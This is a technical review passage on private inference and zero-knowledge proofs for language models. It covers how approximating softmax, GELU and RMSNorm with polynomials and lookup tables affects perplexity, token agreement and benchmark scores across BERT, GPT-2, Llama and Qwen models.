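According to *SecFormer*, CrypTen starts from $3e^{1/2 - d} + 0.003$ and takes ten steps. For large $d$ the exponential vanishes, leaving a guess of 0.003, which is too high for the steps to converge once $d$ exceeds about 667. With $d = 1{,}000$, $r$ starts at −2 and goes to 4, 16 and 256. In softmax, $d$ is a sum of exponentials that are each at most 1, so it cannot exceed the number of tokens. BERT's 512-token inputs therefore keep $d$ below 667, but in a language model with inputs of several thousand tokens, an attention head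 that spreads its attention evenly can push $d$ past that limit.

Layer normalization needs $1/\sqrt{q}$. SecFormer sets $p = 1$ and repeats

$$m = \frac{3 - q}{2}, \qquad p \leftarrow p\,m, \qquad q \leftarrow q\,m^2.$$

If $q$ starts between 0 and 3, it approaches 1 and $p$ approaches one over the square root of the starting value of $q$. To bring $q$ into that range without comparisons, SecFormer adds up the squared deviations from the vector's mean and divides the sum by 2,000, a constant chosen so that $q$ should lie between 0.001 and 2.99. Eleven steps are then enough. A very small $q$ grows by a factor of at most 2.25 per step, so a wider range would take more steps.

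Suppose one entry of the vector is 100 away from the mean and the rest are close to it. The squared deviations add up to about 10,000, so $q$ starts at 5. Then $m$ is −1, so each step leaves $q$ at 5 and flips the sign of $p$. After eleven steps $p$ is −1, though it should be 0.45. The layer's normalized vector therefore has the wrong sign and is more than twice the right size.

SecFormer scored well on BERT, so its test inputs probably stayed in range. A constant chosen for one network may not suit another, because some inputs produce much larger activations. Solberg found unusual tokens in the Qwen3 models with activations far larger than those of ordinary text.

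### Replacements that are not close

The fastest designs give up on following the original curve. Li, Shao and colleagues replace GELU with a quadratic that earlier researchers had fitted to ReLU, the simpler activation function $\max(0, x)$:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) \approx 0.125x^2 + 0.25x + 0.5.$$

THE-X, an early homomorphic system, replaces GELU with ReLU itself and leaves the comparison to the user, who decrypts the value.

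| Input | GELU | BOLT's piecewise polynomial | ReLU (THE-X) | Quadratic (MPCFormer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | $a_0$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.9999 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

BOLT's value at 0 is the constant term of its fitted polynomial, which must be close to zero for the fit to be accurate. ReLU matches GELU at −4, 0 and 4, but is 0.17 too high at −0.75 and 0.75. The quadratic is off by 0.5 at 0 and 4, and by 1.5 at −4. It rises without limit as inputs become more negative, so it turns an input of −10 into 10.5, where GELU would give almost 0.

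MPCFormer's replacement for softmax is

$$\frac{(x_i + c)^2}{\sum_j (x_j + c)^2},$$

with $c = 5$ in the experiments. The weights still add up to one, and the protocol needs neither exponentials nor a maximum. For scores of 2, 0 and −2, softmax gives weights of 87%, 12% and 2%, whereas the replacement gives 59%, 30% and 11%. The difference is larger in long texts. If one token has a score of 10 and a thousand others have 0, softmax gives the first token 96% of the attention, and the replacement gives it 0.9%. The replacement also rises again below −5, so a score of −12 earns the same weight as a score of 2.

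That last property breaks ordinary masking. Transformers hide a token, such as padding or a word that comes later in the text, by adding minus infinity to its score, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Squaring that score would give infinity, so Li, Shao and colleagues instead multiply the squared values of hidden tokens by zero.

Secure systems also modify layer normalization. According to Li, Zhou and colleagues, THE-X drops the mean and variance and only multiplies each entry by one learned constant and adds another. Iron, a two-party system, folds the scaling step into the next layer's weights. BOLT's developers object that this folding ignores the residual connection, which carries a layer's input past it unchanged, and that a model converted this way performs close to random guessing.

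### Distillation changes the weights too

A network with such replacements no longer works with its old weights, which had adapted to GELU and softmax during training. Li, Shao and colleagues repair it by knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The teacher is the original model, and the student starts as a copy of it with the replacement functions. Training reduces the squared difference between the two models at four places: the token vectors that enter the first layer, the attention weights in each layer, each layer's output vectors, and the final prediction.

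Ordinary retraining on the task's correct answers is much less effective than distillation. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the original BERT-base averages 82.8. With both quadratics, it averages 80.3 after distillation and 60.9 after ordinary retraining. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatical, the retrained network's answers have zero correlation with the correct ones.

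Replacing GELU with a quadratic makes the network hard to train, but distillation recovers most of the lost score. Replacing softmax does less harm under ordinary retraining but leaves a larger drop in score after distillation. On three of the GLUE tasks, the original model averages 73.1. With only GELU replaced, the average is 43.0 after ordinary retraining and 72.6 after distillation. With only softmax replaced, it is 69.7 after retraining and 71.0 after distillation.

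Here the distilled student is the earlier $M_Q$ and the teacher is $M$, and the developer commits to the student's weights. An auditor who had the teacher's weights could not reproduce the student by rounding them. The auditor would also need the training data and procedure, and would have to repeat the training exactly.

How closely the two models match also depends on which texts the student was trained on. Li, Shao and colleagues found that about 5% of a small task's training examples were enough to produce a good student. For RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, that is roughly 125 examples. This is convenient for a developer who needs a classifier for one task, but a chat model has to behave well on far more varied inputs. If a developer distilled a chat model on everyday conversations, nothing in the training would specifically preserve its refusals of dangerous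 requests.

MPCFormer includes a small test against programs that alter a text to make BERT misclassify it. One of them, BERT-Attack, succeeded 88% of the time against the teacher and 91% against the student. Another, HotFlip, succeeded 55% of the time against the teacher and 51% against the student. The paper calls the overall effect moderate. These attacks target classifiers, so the results are weak evidence of how a chat model would respond to prompts that try to talk it out of a refusal.

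Closer approximations can involve retraining too. Nimbus averages 82.53 on GLUE with BERT-base's original weights, and light fine-tuning raises that to 83.04, close to the original model's 83.12. The version without fine-tuning may still be preferable for an audit, because it keeps the original weights.

### How much accuracy is lost

Most accuracy results date from 2022 to 2024 and concern BERT. The table compares several systems on RTE and gives each system's largest drop among the GLUE tasks reported for it. The figures for PUMA, BumbleBee, BOLT, NEXUS and THE-X come from the survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues.

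| System | Model | RTE accuracy, original | RTE accuracy, private version | Largest drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | BERT-base | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0.3 (CoLA) |
| BumbleBee | BERT-base | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0.8 (CoLA) |
| BOLT | BERT-base | 69.7 | 69.3 | 1.2 (STS-B) |
| NEXUS, homomorphic | BERT-base | 70.0 | 69.9 | 0.4 (QNLI) |
| Nimbus, before fine-tuning | BERT-base | 67.9 | 66.8 | 1.2 (QNLI) |
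| SecFormer | BERT-base | 69.7 | 69.0 | 1.7 (STS-B) |
| MPCFormer | BERT-base | 69.7 | 64.9 | 8.8 (STS-B) |
| THE-X, homomorphic | BERT-Tiny | 58.6 | 58.1 | 4.4 (STS-B) |

As expected, piecewise polynomials lower scores by about a point at most, while aggressive replacements lower them by several points on some tasks. Several systems do worst on STS-B, which measures graded similarity scores and so can reveal small shifts that a yes-or-no test can hide. The loss may be very small on an easier task. MPCFormer's accuracy at classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative fell only from 94.1% to 93.9%.

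SecFormer keeps MPCFormer's softmax replacement but approximates GELU accurately, and it also uses distillation. Its paper reports a much wider difference between the two systems on BERT-large, where the original model averages 82.1 over five tasks, SecFormer 80.8 and MPCFormer 56.1. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MPCFormer, because Li, Shao and colleagues had used a milder, ReLU-based softmax replacement for BERT-large and reported a drop of less than one point on a different set of tasks. Still, the result for the double quadratic suggests that distillation may not repair a substitution in a 24-layer network even if it can in a 12-layer one.

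Differences of a few tenths of a point deserve little weight. Iron's private version scored one point higher than its original on RTE, but encryption is very unlikely to have caused the improvement. For BOLT, the survey shows a gain of 0.4 points on SST-2, another GLUE task, while Li, Yang and colleagues cite a loss of 0.6.

The scores also don't all measure the same thing. Li, Shao and colleagues evaluated MPCFormer's accuracy in an ordinary machine-learning library and used CrypTen only for the timings, so their scores reflect the new functions and weights but not errors from fixed-point truncation. SecFormer's paper lists scores for PUMA that match the original model's to the last digit on all five tasks and for both sizes of BERT, so they may not come from a separate run.

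There is less evidence on models that write text. The survey gives PUMA's perplexity for three sizes of GPT-2 on WikiText-103, another set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity was unchanged at 16.284 for the smallest model, and rose from 12.536 to 12.540 for the middle one and from 10.142 to 10.161 for the largest. The increases are tiny, though they grow with the size of the model. With NEXUS, GPT-2 scored 85.3% on a test of filling in missing words, compared with 85.7% for the original. PUMA took 200 seconds to produce one token from an eight-token prompt with LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, but the survey gives no accuracy score for that model.

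Work from 2026 still concentrates on small models. Zhu and colleagues run both GPT-2 and BERT, but they claim near-original accuracy only for BERT-base on three GLUE tasks. Shen and colleagues write that private inference has mainly dealt with models the size of BERT and GPT-2, with some tests on LLaMA-7B, and that practical models can be a hundred times larger than the models existing systems can handle.

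## How well do the lookup tables in zero-knowledge proofs preserve a language model?

The prover in a zero-knowledge proof runs the network itself and has access to every value, unlike the computers in secure computation or homomorphic encryption, so it can look up GELU's output in a table. It then has to prove that it read the table correctly. Proof systems for language models use tables for most exponentials, activation functions and normalization steps, so the circuit model's fidelity depends heavily on how finely the tables divide their inputs.

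### How a proof checks a table

Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, build their proof system on an identity between fractions. Let $S_i$ be the prover's secret values and $T_j$ the entries of a public table. Every secret value occurs in the table exactly when there are counts $m_j$ for which

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{X + S_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{X + T_j}$$

holds as an identity in $X$. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the secret values are 1, 1 and 3. The prover counts how often it used each entry, which gives 0, 2, 0 and 1, and both sides become $2/(X+1) + 1/(X+3)$. A secret value of 5 would put $1/(X+5)$ on the left, and no choice of counts can produce that term on the right. The verifier tests the identity at one random $X$, where a false identity has almost no chance of holding.

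For a function $f$, the table holds pairs $(x, f(x))$. The verifier picks a random number $\alpha$, and the prover combines each pair into the single value $x + \alpha f(x)$ before running the same check. A correct input paired with a wrong output almost certainly fails, because its combined value won't be in the table.

The check is exact, but only with respect to the table. It establishes that the prover used the entry for $x$, and the designer of the table decides how close that entry is to the true function. In the common design, a table with $B$-bit inputs has $2^B$ entries, spaced evenly over a range $[a, b]$ that the converter chose during calibration. The step between entries is about $(b-a)/2^B$. Rounding moves an input by up to half a step, so the output is off by up to roughly

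$$|f'(x)| \cdot \frac{b-a}{2^{B+1}}.$$

Yoon and colleagues use a lookup table for the exponential in softmax that covers inputs from −20 to 0. With 16 bits, the inputs are spaced 0.0003 apart and the result is off by at most 0.015%. With 8 bits, the spacing is 0.078 and the error can reach 4%.

A designer can sometimes split one huge table into several small ones. The activation function ReLU usually follows a matrix product, which must be rescaled. If the product can take 65,536 × 65,536 values, a single table for rescaling and ReLU would have 4.3 billion entries. Sun and colleagues instead split the product into a quotient and a remainder, each with its own table of 65,536 entries.

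### Softmax and normalization in zkLLM and zkGPT

Softmax does not fit in a table as it stands, because each attention weight depends on the whole row of scores. Sun and colleagues use the fact that subtracting the same number from every score leaves softmax unchanged. The prover chooses the number that makes the exponentials add up to one, so no division is necessary. It then splits each shifted score into digits. Take a score of −2.37, stored as 237 hundredths:

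$$e^{-2.37} = e^{-2} \times e^{-0.3} \times e^{-0.07} = 0.1353 \times 0.7408 \times 0.9324 = 0.0935.$$

Three tables of ten entries each replace one table of a thousand. For the lowest digits, zkLLM uses a factor of 1 instead of the exponential. In this example that would give 0.1003, which is 7% too high, but in a real system the lowest digit represents a much smaller amount.

In zkLLM, the prover subtracts a number from each row of attention scores so that the resulting weights add up to one. It does not prove that this number is right, and the verifier checks only that the weights add up to one within a fixed tolerance, which has to leave room for rounding. Two neighbouring numbers may both pass, so the circuit model may allow slightly different attention weights for the same prompt.

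For normalization, zkLLM uses two lookups in a row. The first scales the input down to fit a table of reasonable size, and the second returns one over the square root. For GELU, it uses the approximation $x/(1 + e^{-1.702x})$, which needs only the exponential.

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, present a system that proves a run of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds on an ordinary server. They measured the error of zkLLM's GELU formula at up to 0.020 for inputs between −4 and 4, compared with 0.012 for their own piecewise polynomial. zkGPT looks up exponentials in a table, but it needs no table of square roots. The prover supplies the rounded root $y$ of an integer $x$ as an extra secret value and shows that

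$$(2y-1)^2 \le 4x \le (2y+1)^2 - 1.$$

For $x = 150$, the square root is about 12.25. The value $y = 12$ passes because $4x = 600$ lies between $(2y-1)^2 = 529$ and $(2y+1)^2 - 1 = 624$, while 11 and 13 both fail. Division works the same way. Qu and colleagues also merge steps to reduce rounding. An ordinary conversion would round a vector's mean, then its variance, then the root of the variance. zkGPT checks the root directly against the exact sums, so it rounds only once and gets the nearest integer to the true value.

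With 16-bit values throughout, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29.3 to 29.5 on WikiText-2, from 41.3 to 41.7 on the Penn Treebank and from 48.4 to 48.7 on LAMBADA. These losses are small, but GPT-2 dates from 2019. Yoon and colleagues point out that designers of such systems had tested their conversions only on the models in their own papers, and that the techniques may not work as well on others.

### Nine models in simulated integer arithmetic

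Yoon and colleagues compared conversions across nine language models, ranging in size from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. Writing integer code for every combination of precisions would have taken too long, so they simulated the integer arithmetic in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The simulation rounds a tensor to the permitted integers, converts these back to floating-point numbers and multiplies them as usual.

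The simulation leaves several operations in floating point that a real circuit would have to perform in integers:

- the dot products that produce the attention scores, and the weighted sums that follow softmax
- the rotations that encode each token's position
- masking and sums, including the mean square inside RMSNorm
- the selection of the highest-scoring experts

A real circuit model could therefore differ more from the original than the simulated one does. But the simulation uses one scale per tensor, and a system with finer scales, such as Solberg's, might stay closer to the original at the same precision.

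Yoon and colleagues checked the simulation on nine matrix products from GPT-2 Small. With 16-bit weights and activations, conversion to integers changed the results by 0.07%. But when the simulation ran in BF16, it differed from true integer arithmetic by 0.17%. They loaded their models in BF16, so at the highest precision the simulation's rounding error may be larger than the effect being measured. This error cannot explain a thousandfold rise in perplexity, but it makes differences in the third decimal place largely uninformative.

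In the first test, only the linear layers were converted, and the other functions were kept exact. Reducing the weights to 8 bits with 16-bit activations left perplexity below about 1.2 times its BF16 value. Reducing the activations to 8 bits with 16-bit weights raised perplexity above 10 times its BF16 value for most models, and most needed 12- or 14-bit activations to get close to the original. Larger models were not consistently more sensitive than smaller ones.

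The fixed scales cause much of the damage at 12 bits. On C4, a collection of web pages, Llama-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 9.12 in BF16 and 17.30 with 12-bit weights and activations and fixed scales. When each token's activations get a scale computed at run time, perplexity falls to 9.13. This change both gives every token its own scale and adapts the scale to the prompt, so the experiment does not show which of the two helped. At 16 bits the choice of scale hardly mattered, and every variant stayed within about 1.2% of the original.

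The next step was to replace the nonlinear functions with lookup tables. The following ratios compare each model's perplexity on WikiText-2 with that of the same model with 16-bit linear layers and exact functions. The last column shows the ratios after raising only the RMSNorm tables to 24 bits, a repair that Yoon and colleagues report for four models.

| Model | 12-bit tables | 16-bit tables | 16-bit tables, 24-bit for RMSNorm |
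|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.011 | 1.000 | – |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.002 | 1.001 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.002 | 1.000 | – |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,356 | 3.07 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 126 | 1.000 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,255 | 1,497 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,248 | 1,127 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | over 10,000 | 32.5 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 148 | 131 | 1.001 |

Every model, including GPT-2, failed with 8-bit tables. With 16-bit tables, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose from about 7.4 to about 11,000, so its next-token predictions were on average as uncertain as a random pick from about 11,000 candidates.

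### Why one table ruined the larger models

To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues used a 16-bit table for one kind of function at a time and kept the rest exact. In Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the RMSNorm tables alone caused nearly all the damage. These tables supply RMSNorm's multiplier, which is one over the square root of the vector's mean square.

At one RMSNorm operation in Qwen2.5-7B, the mean squares seen during calibration ranged from 0 to 65,461. A 16-bit lookup table has 65,536 entries, so spacing them evenly over that range put them 0.9989 apart. Any mean square below about 0.5 therefore rounded to zero, which happened for 66% of the inputs.

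| Mean square | Correct multiplier | With a 16-bit table | With a 24-bit table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 5.00 | entry for zero | 5.06 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | entry for zero | 2.00 |
| 1.4 | 0.845 | 1.00 | 0.845 |
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

The table's entry for zero depends on the conversion. If the entry is $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\epsilon$ is one millionth, a common choice, the entry is 1,000. Whatever its value, two thirds of the vectors get the same multiplier regardless of their size, and the errors pass into the next layers. Most of the table's entries cover inputs in the thousands, where the function is almost flat and a much larger step would be enough.

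A mean square of 65,461 means that the vector's entries have a typical size of 256. For two thirds of the vectors, the typical size was below 0.71. These sizes differ by a factor of about 360, which 16 bits could easily represent, but their squares differ by a factor of about 131,000, which is more than the number of entries in the table. The very large vectors may well come from the kind of unusual token that Solberg found in the Qwen3 models, though Yoon and colleagues do not trace their source.

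Raising the table to 24 bits cuts the step to 0.0039, and none of the sampled inputs then rounds to zero. Narrowing the range instead would not help, because a table that stopped at 100 would give a vector with a mean square of 65,461 a multiplier of 0.1 instead of 0.0039, and the vector would enter the next layer 25 times too large.

zkGPT's range check has no table that spans the squared values, so it avoids this particular failure. It still has to store the root on the same scale as the activations. If outliers make that scale coarse, the roots of ordinary vectors could lose precision too. Its published results are for GPT-2 and do not settle the matter.

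Yoon and colleagues separately tested lookup tables for eight kinds of function in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The RMSNorm tables alone raised perplexity by only 4%, and the eight perplexity ratios multiply to about 1.04. Using all the tables together multiplied perplexity by 131. Making only the RMSNorm step exact brought the ratio back to 1.003, so the failure came from RMSNorm errors in combination with others, which an auditor testing each table separately would have missed.

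### What a larger table costs

A 24-bit table has 16.8 million entries and takes 64 MiB of memory, compared with 256 KiB for a 16-bit one. To see how table size affects proving time, Yoon and colleagues varied it in DeepProve (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), a proof system built for GPT-2 and Google's newer open model Gemma 3. In GPT-2 Small, they varied the tables for GELU and the exponential.

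| Tables for GELU and exponential | Total proving time | Part due to the tables |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 105 s | 0.5 s |
| 16-bit | 103 s | 1.3 s |
| 24-bit | 266 s | 104 s |

The work needed to prove lookups grows with both the size of the table and the number of lookups, which stayed at 0.82 million. Up to 16 bits, the tables are a negligible part of the work, so shrinking them makes little difference, but at 24 bits they account for much of it. Reducing the weights or the activations from 16 bits to 8 changed the total work by less than 5%, so a developer using this kind of system gains almost nothing from low precision.

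The repair needs 24-bit tables only for RMSNorm, so it should add less proving time than making every table that large. But Yoon and colleagues didn't measure the proving time for a repaired model. Memory limits restricted their complete proofs to the GPT-2 family, which doesn't need the repair.

Other proof systems have different costs. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, use a lookup method called cq, whose proving time does not depend on the table's size. It requires preprocessing, which Qu and colleagues put at the order of $n \log n$ steps for a table of $n$ entries, though the prover needs to do this only once per table. zkGPT uses a method called Lasso, which is cheap for very large tables that split into smaller ones. The exponential splits because $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, but one over a square root has no such rule for sums. It does have one for products. If $x = 4^k m$, then

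$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{x}} = \frac{2^{-k}}{\sqrt{m}},$$

so a small table for $m$ between 1 and 4 could serve any positive input. The prover would also have to show that it chose $k$ correctly. This would put the precision where the function is steep, and a uniform table cannot do that without becoming enormous.

### How close the repaired models are

Perplexity depends only on the probability a model gives to the token that came next in the text, so two models with the same perplexity can assign different probabilities to the other tokens. In an appendix, Yoon and colleagues compare the full next-token distributions of five models with those of the BF16 originals over 8,192 tokens. They used 24-bit tables for the main RMSNorm steps and 16-bit tables elsewhere, except in Qwen2.5-3B, which had 16-bit tables throughout. Top-five overlap is the share of one model's five most likely tokens that are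 also in the other's top five. These are the WikiText-2 results.

| Model | KL divergence, 16-bit | Top-five overlap, 16-bit | KL divergence, 12-bit | Top-five overlap, 12-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0037 | 96.1% | 0.041 | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0150 | 93.6% | 0.215 | 77.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0041 | 96.3% | 0.552 | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.0046 | 95.8% | 0.100 | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0055 | 96.0% | 0.105 | 84.9% |

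The headings refer to the precision of weights and activations. At 16 bits, a 96% overlap means that about one position in five has a different token somewhere in the top five. Replacing the tables with exact functions hardly changes the KL divergence of the four larger models, so most of this gap comes from the linear layers. The exception is Qwen2.5-3B, whose tables raise the KL divergence from 0.0018 to 0.0037, even though they left perplexity unchanged to three decimal places.

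Perplexity is an average, so a small change in it can hide larger changes in individual predictions. With exact functions, Qwen3-30B-A3B's perplexity is about 3% higher at 12 bits (8.67) than at 16 bits (8.39). But the 12-bit model with tables disagrees with the original on 15% of the top-five tokens.

Yoon and colleagues also tested the models on more than 16,000 multiple-choice questions from ARC-Easy and MMLU. The 16-bit versions with repaired tables kept the original models' accuracy, while the accuracy of the 12-bit versions varied, with a larger loss for Llama-3.1-8B. All of these results come from ordinary text and exam questions. With more unusual prompts, more inputs might fall outside a table's calibrated range, and the simulation moves those inputs to the nearest end of the table.

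### Why GPT-2 is a poor test

Many of the accuracy claims for these proof systems are based on GPT-2. *NANOZK* reports that its table approximations preserve perplexity exactly on models of GPT-2's size. This is plausible, since Yoon and colleagues found almost the same thing with 16-bit tables, but it does little to predict how the approximations would affect a larger model.

GPT-2 and the models that failed differ in more than size. GPT-2 uses layer normalization, while the Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, so a test on GPT-2 doesn't include the step that caused their failures. Its activations also tolerate low precision better. At 12 bits with exact functions, GPT-2 Small's perplexity on WikiText-2 rises by about 3%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rises by 73%. Parameter count alone doesn't predict which models will fail. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, was unharmed by 16-bit tables, but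 the smaller TinyLlama's perplexity tripled. Qwen2.5-3B was fine with 16-bit tables and failed with 12-bit ones, so a model can be close to failing without any sign of it in its perplexity.

The result for Gemma 3 would be more informative, because that model does use RMSNorm. Gailly and colleagues state that DeepProve works on both GPT-2 and Gemma 3 "without any significant loss in accuracy". A copy of the project's documentation, *deep prove*, gives a figure only for GPT-2, a cosine similarity of at least 99.6% to the floating-point results at 12 bits. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, and two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 99.6% differ by about 9% of their length. If the figure refers to logits, it is also weak evidence that the two models choose the same token, because their logits can have a cosine similarity above 99.99% and still give different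 greedy tokens when the top two are nearly tied.

In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) build proofs from reusable operators that developers can combine for any architecture, and they claim better numerical fidelity than earlier systems. Chen and colleagues' system supports 61 kinds of layer, enough for every model in the MLPerf Edge benchmark suite, from image classifiers to language models. This flexibility makes it easier to build proofs for a new model, but a proof system that supports RMSNorm can still use a table with the wrong range for a particular network. The converter has to measure the range of values at each step of each network, and someone then has to compare the complete circuit model with the original.

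## How often does the converted model choose a different token?

Perplexity and KL divergence describe a model's probabilities, but users read the tokens it chooses. A conversion that barely changes the probabilities can still change the chosen token when the original model's top two tokens are almost equally likely.

### From a small error to a different text

Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ be the original model's two highest logits, and let the conversion add errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ to them. The runner-up overtakes the original's greedy token when

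$$e_2 - e_1 > \ell_1 - \ell_2.$$

The right-hand side is the margin. An error that raises both logits equally has no effect on which token is chosen. If the errors in the two logits differ by 0.3, they can change the choice only if the margin is below 0.3. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so researchers give margins in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. At a margin of 0.1 nats the top token is 1.1 times as likely as the runner-up, and at 5 nats it is 148 times as likely.

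Each token that a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. If the original begins its answer to a maths problem with "The" and the circuit model begins with "Okay", they are continuing different texts from then on. They may reach the same number in different words, or one may make a mistake that the other avoids. Even two identical models would continue differently from those two openings, so the answers can keep differing without any further conversion error.

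### Agreement on the same text

Token agreement avoids this complication by giving both models the same preceding text at every position. Solberg measured it for Sable's integer versions of three Qwen models, using the WikiText-2 test set split into 145 windows of 2,048 tokens, which gives 296,815 predictions. The models also answered all 14,042 MMLU questions and the 1,319 questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that a model answers by writing out its reasoning and a final number.

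For comparison, Solberg simulated two 8-bit formats that providers already use, FP8 and SmoothQuant INT8. Both round the inputs of the matrix multiplications but leave steps such as softmax in floating point.

| Model | Version | Perplexity against BF16 | Token agreement with BF16 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | BF16 | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | +0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
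| | INT8 | +1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| | Sable | +8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | BF16 | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | +0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| | INT8 | +1.7% | 92.4% | 81.8% | 94.2% |
| | Sable | +6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | BF16 | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| | FP8 | +0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| | INT8 | −0.4% | 95.5% | 79.5% | 92.1% |
| | Sable | +1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

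Sable's versions chose a different token from BF16 at 11% to 18% of positions, about three times as often as FP8 and a little over twice as often as INT8. Their test scores fell by only 1.4 to 1.6 points on MMLU and 0.6 to 1.7 points on GSM8K.

Perplexity predicts agreement poorly. Sable raised perplexity more on Qwen2.5-32B than on Qwen3-32B, yet agreement was higher on Qwen2.5-32B. The INT8 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B had slightly lower perplexity than the original but chose a different token at one position in 22.

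An 8-bit version also differs from the BF16 original. Suppose a provider serves Qwen2.5-32B in FP8 and proves the Sable version. The FP8 version disagrees with BF16 at 4.5% of positions, and the Sable version at 13.7%. If Sable makes the same change everywhere FP8 disagrees with BF16, the two versions differ from each other at 9.2% of positions. If the two sets of positions don't overlap, they differ at 18.2%. The published figures do not narrow that range.

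FlashProve seems to stay closer to its original than Sable does, though the comparison is loose because the underlying models are different. According to Solberg, Anthropic found that the integer model's greedy token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of WikiText-2 text, and ran no task benchmark. FlashProve also starts from four-bit weights, and Solberg doesn't say in the summary whether the 16-bit model used those weights or Meta's own. If it used the four-bit weights, the two figures exclude any changes the four-bit compression had already caused.

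### Equal scores, different answers

On WikiText-2, the BF16 version of Qwen2.5-32B predicted the actual next token 62.0% of the time, and Sable's version 60.4%. The greedy token changed at about 40,700 positions, but the number of correct predictions fell by fewer than 5,000. At the other positions, either both versions were wrong, or a newly correct prediction offset a newly incorrect one.

The original and converted models can also get similar benchmark scores while answering different questions correctly. Let $L$ be the share of questions that only the original answers correctly, and $G$ the share that only the converted model does. Conversion changes the score by $G - L$, but the share of answers that flip between right and wrong is $G + L$, which can't be calculated from the two scores alone.

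Solberg counted both kinds of flip on GSM8K:

| | Solved only by BF16 | Solved only by Sable | Flips | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 31 | 85 (6.4%) | −1.7 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50 | 32 | 82 (6.2%) | −1.4 points |

For Qwen3-32B, 85 problems flipped between right and wrong, nearly four times as many as the fall in score suggests. If 43 had flipped one way and 42 the other, the two scores would have been almost identical. The actual split is uneven enough to suggest a real loss of ability. If flips were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time for Qwen3-32B and about 5% of the time for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Problems that the original and converted models both got wrong, but with different numbers, do not count as flips.

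The opening words of the answers changed far more often. Under the test's prompt, Qwen3-32B sometimes starts with a conversational phrase such as "Okay, let's see". The BF16 original did this in 92 of its 1,319 answers, Sable's version in 527 and the INT8 version in 324. At least 435 answers, a third of the total, therefore opened differently in Sable's version than in the original, and at least 232 did in the INT8 version. The INT8 version still scored 94.2%, slightly above the original's 93.9%.

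Solberg attributes most of Sable's loss on this test to the change of style. Sable's conversational answers were right 89.2% of the time and its direct answers 94.2%. With the original's mix of styles and its own success rate in each, Sable would have scored about 93.9%, the same as BF16. The models ran without the chat template that a deployed assistant would use, which may have made the probabilities of different openings unusually close. Still, the result suggests how much a model's text can change while its score stays similar.

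The number of flipped answers also depends on how confident the original model was. On a sample of MMLU questions, the median margin between the BF16 model's best and second-best answers was 8.3 nats for Qwen2.5-32B, but only 5.6 and 5.8 nats for the two Qwen3 models. Sable's error on that margin was about the same for all three, between 1.8 and 2.3 nats. Errors of that size seldom overturn a large margin, so more answers flipped in the less confident models. Solberg calculates that the smaller margins account for about 85% of the extra flips in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 60% of those in Qwen3-32B. These measurements used an earlier calibration of the integer models, which was less accurate than the one used for the scores above. They suggest that an acceptable flip count for one model is weak evidence that another model's will be acceptable, even when the same program converted both.

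### Where Sable loses precision

To find out which roundings cause the disagreement, Solberg made one step of the integer model more precise at a time. In Qwen2.5-32B, rounding queries and keys to 8 bits had the largest effect. Using 12 bits instead removed 37% of the excess perplexity (on a logarithmic scale) and raised agreement from 86.3% to 88.6%. Computing softmax in floating point or using a finer SiLU brought no improvement, and calibrating on Wikipedia text instead of the technical document made no difference. Solberg has not found the source of the remaining 63% but suspects the 8-bit activations that enter every matrix product.

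The Qwen3 models are sensitive to rounding in different places. Using 12-bit queries and keys closed the whole gap in Qwen3-30B-A3B but only 21% of the gap in Qwen3-32B. In Qwen3-32B, leaving the input to each layer's last matrix product unrounded closed 57% of the gap, and giving that input just one extra bit closed 46%.

Sable could already prove Qwen3-32B with that extra bit, but Solberg did not adopt it because the GSM8K score fell in a test on an earlier calibration, possibly because of another change in style. The 12-bit queries and keys cannot be proved as they stand, and Solberg estimates that with a provable version, proving Qwen2.5-32B would take 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. On the Qwen3 models, dividing the spare range between queries and keys separately for each group of heads raised agreement by about 3 points and MMLU scores by 2.6 and 3.0 points, more than the loss that remains.

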